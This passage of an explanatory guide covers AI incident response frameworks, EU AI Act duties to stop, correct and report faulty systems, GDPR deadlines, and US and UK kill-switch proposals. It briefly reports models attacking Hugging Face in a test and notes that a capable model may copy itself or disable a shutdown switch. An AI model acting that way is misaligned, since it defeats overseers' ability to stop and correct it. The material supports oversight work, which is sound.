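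OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) counts misleading content as an incident, and one of its opening examples is an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. It also has a section on distinguishing AI incidents from cybersecurity incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a chart of responsibilities and a library of sample playbooks. kkmookhey's reading list *Incident response* names five of the playbooks: poisoned training data, prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads), false memories planted in an agent, poisoned document collections and stolen credentials. All five deal with attacks, so none fits a case where a supplier's update makes a tool post false text. A team that adopts either guide should check whether it explains how to withdraw posts and correct emails, and write any missing steps itself.

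The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* draws on both NIST documents and has five phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It cites the cybersecurity guide by the title of the 2012 edition, which NIST replaced in April 2025.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains duties to stop, correct and report faulty AI systems, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and most don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Annex III uses include employment, education, access to essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial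 intelligence*.

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A company that builds its own support tool could be both.

| Article | Who | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure |
| 20 | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, and inform deployers |
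| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that learns its system presents a risk must also investigate the causes immediately.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a probable link between the incident and its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A team covered by this rule therefore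 has another reason to save the faulty model version, prompt and settings before experimenting with them.

Sources give different start dates for incident reporting under Article 73. The EU AI Act website gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The central bank is probably right. The 2026 regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems its reporting duty could cover.

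The rules will cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An ordinary helpdesk summary tool probably isn't high-risk, but it could be if it summarised job applications or claims for public benefits. Providers of systems that generate text now also have a separate duty to mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

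For the support team, the first deadline is more likely to come from data protection law. If the tool posts one customer's personal data on another's ticket, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may give the company only 72 hours to notify the regulator. The regulation has no exception for data that an AI system disclosed by accident.

### Kill switch laws for whole models

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so if a deployed model caused catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI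 models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model and set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had introduced a separate bill in June that would make developers report safety incidents.

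Supporters of the AI kill switch bill argue that no law currently guarantees that these companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. One supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office adds that developers with good shutdown controls will release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt businesses that depend on the model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says the law could be hard to carry out, because a capable model may copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

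*Alex Sobel's amendment* to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposes a broader power. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. Tim Clement-Jones, who proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damages critical infrastructure. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the criticism that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

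These proposals target whole models, AI systems or data centres, and none would require the support team to build a switch for its summaries. But if the US government ordered the supplier to suspend its model, the effect on the team would be like a provider outage with no known end date. The team would need a model from another supplier or a link to the original messages.
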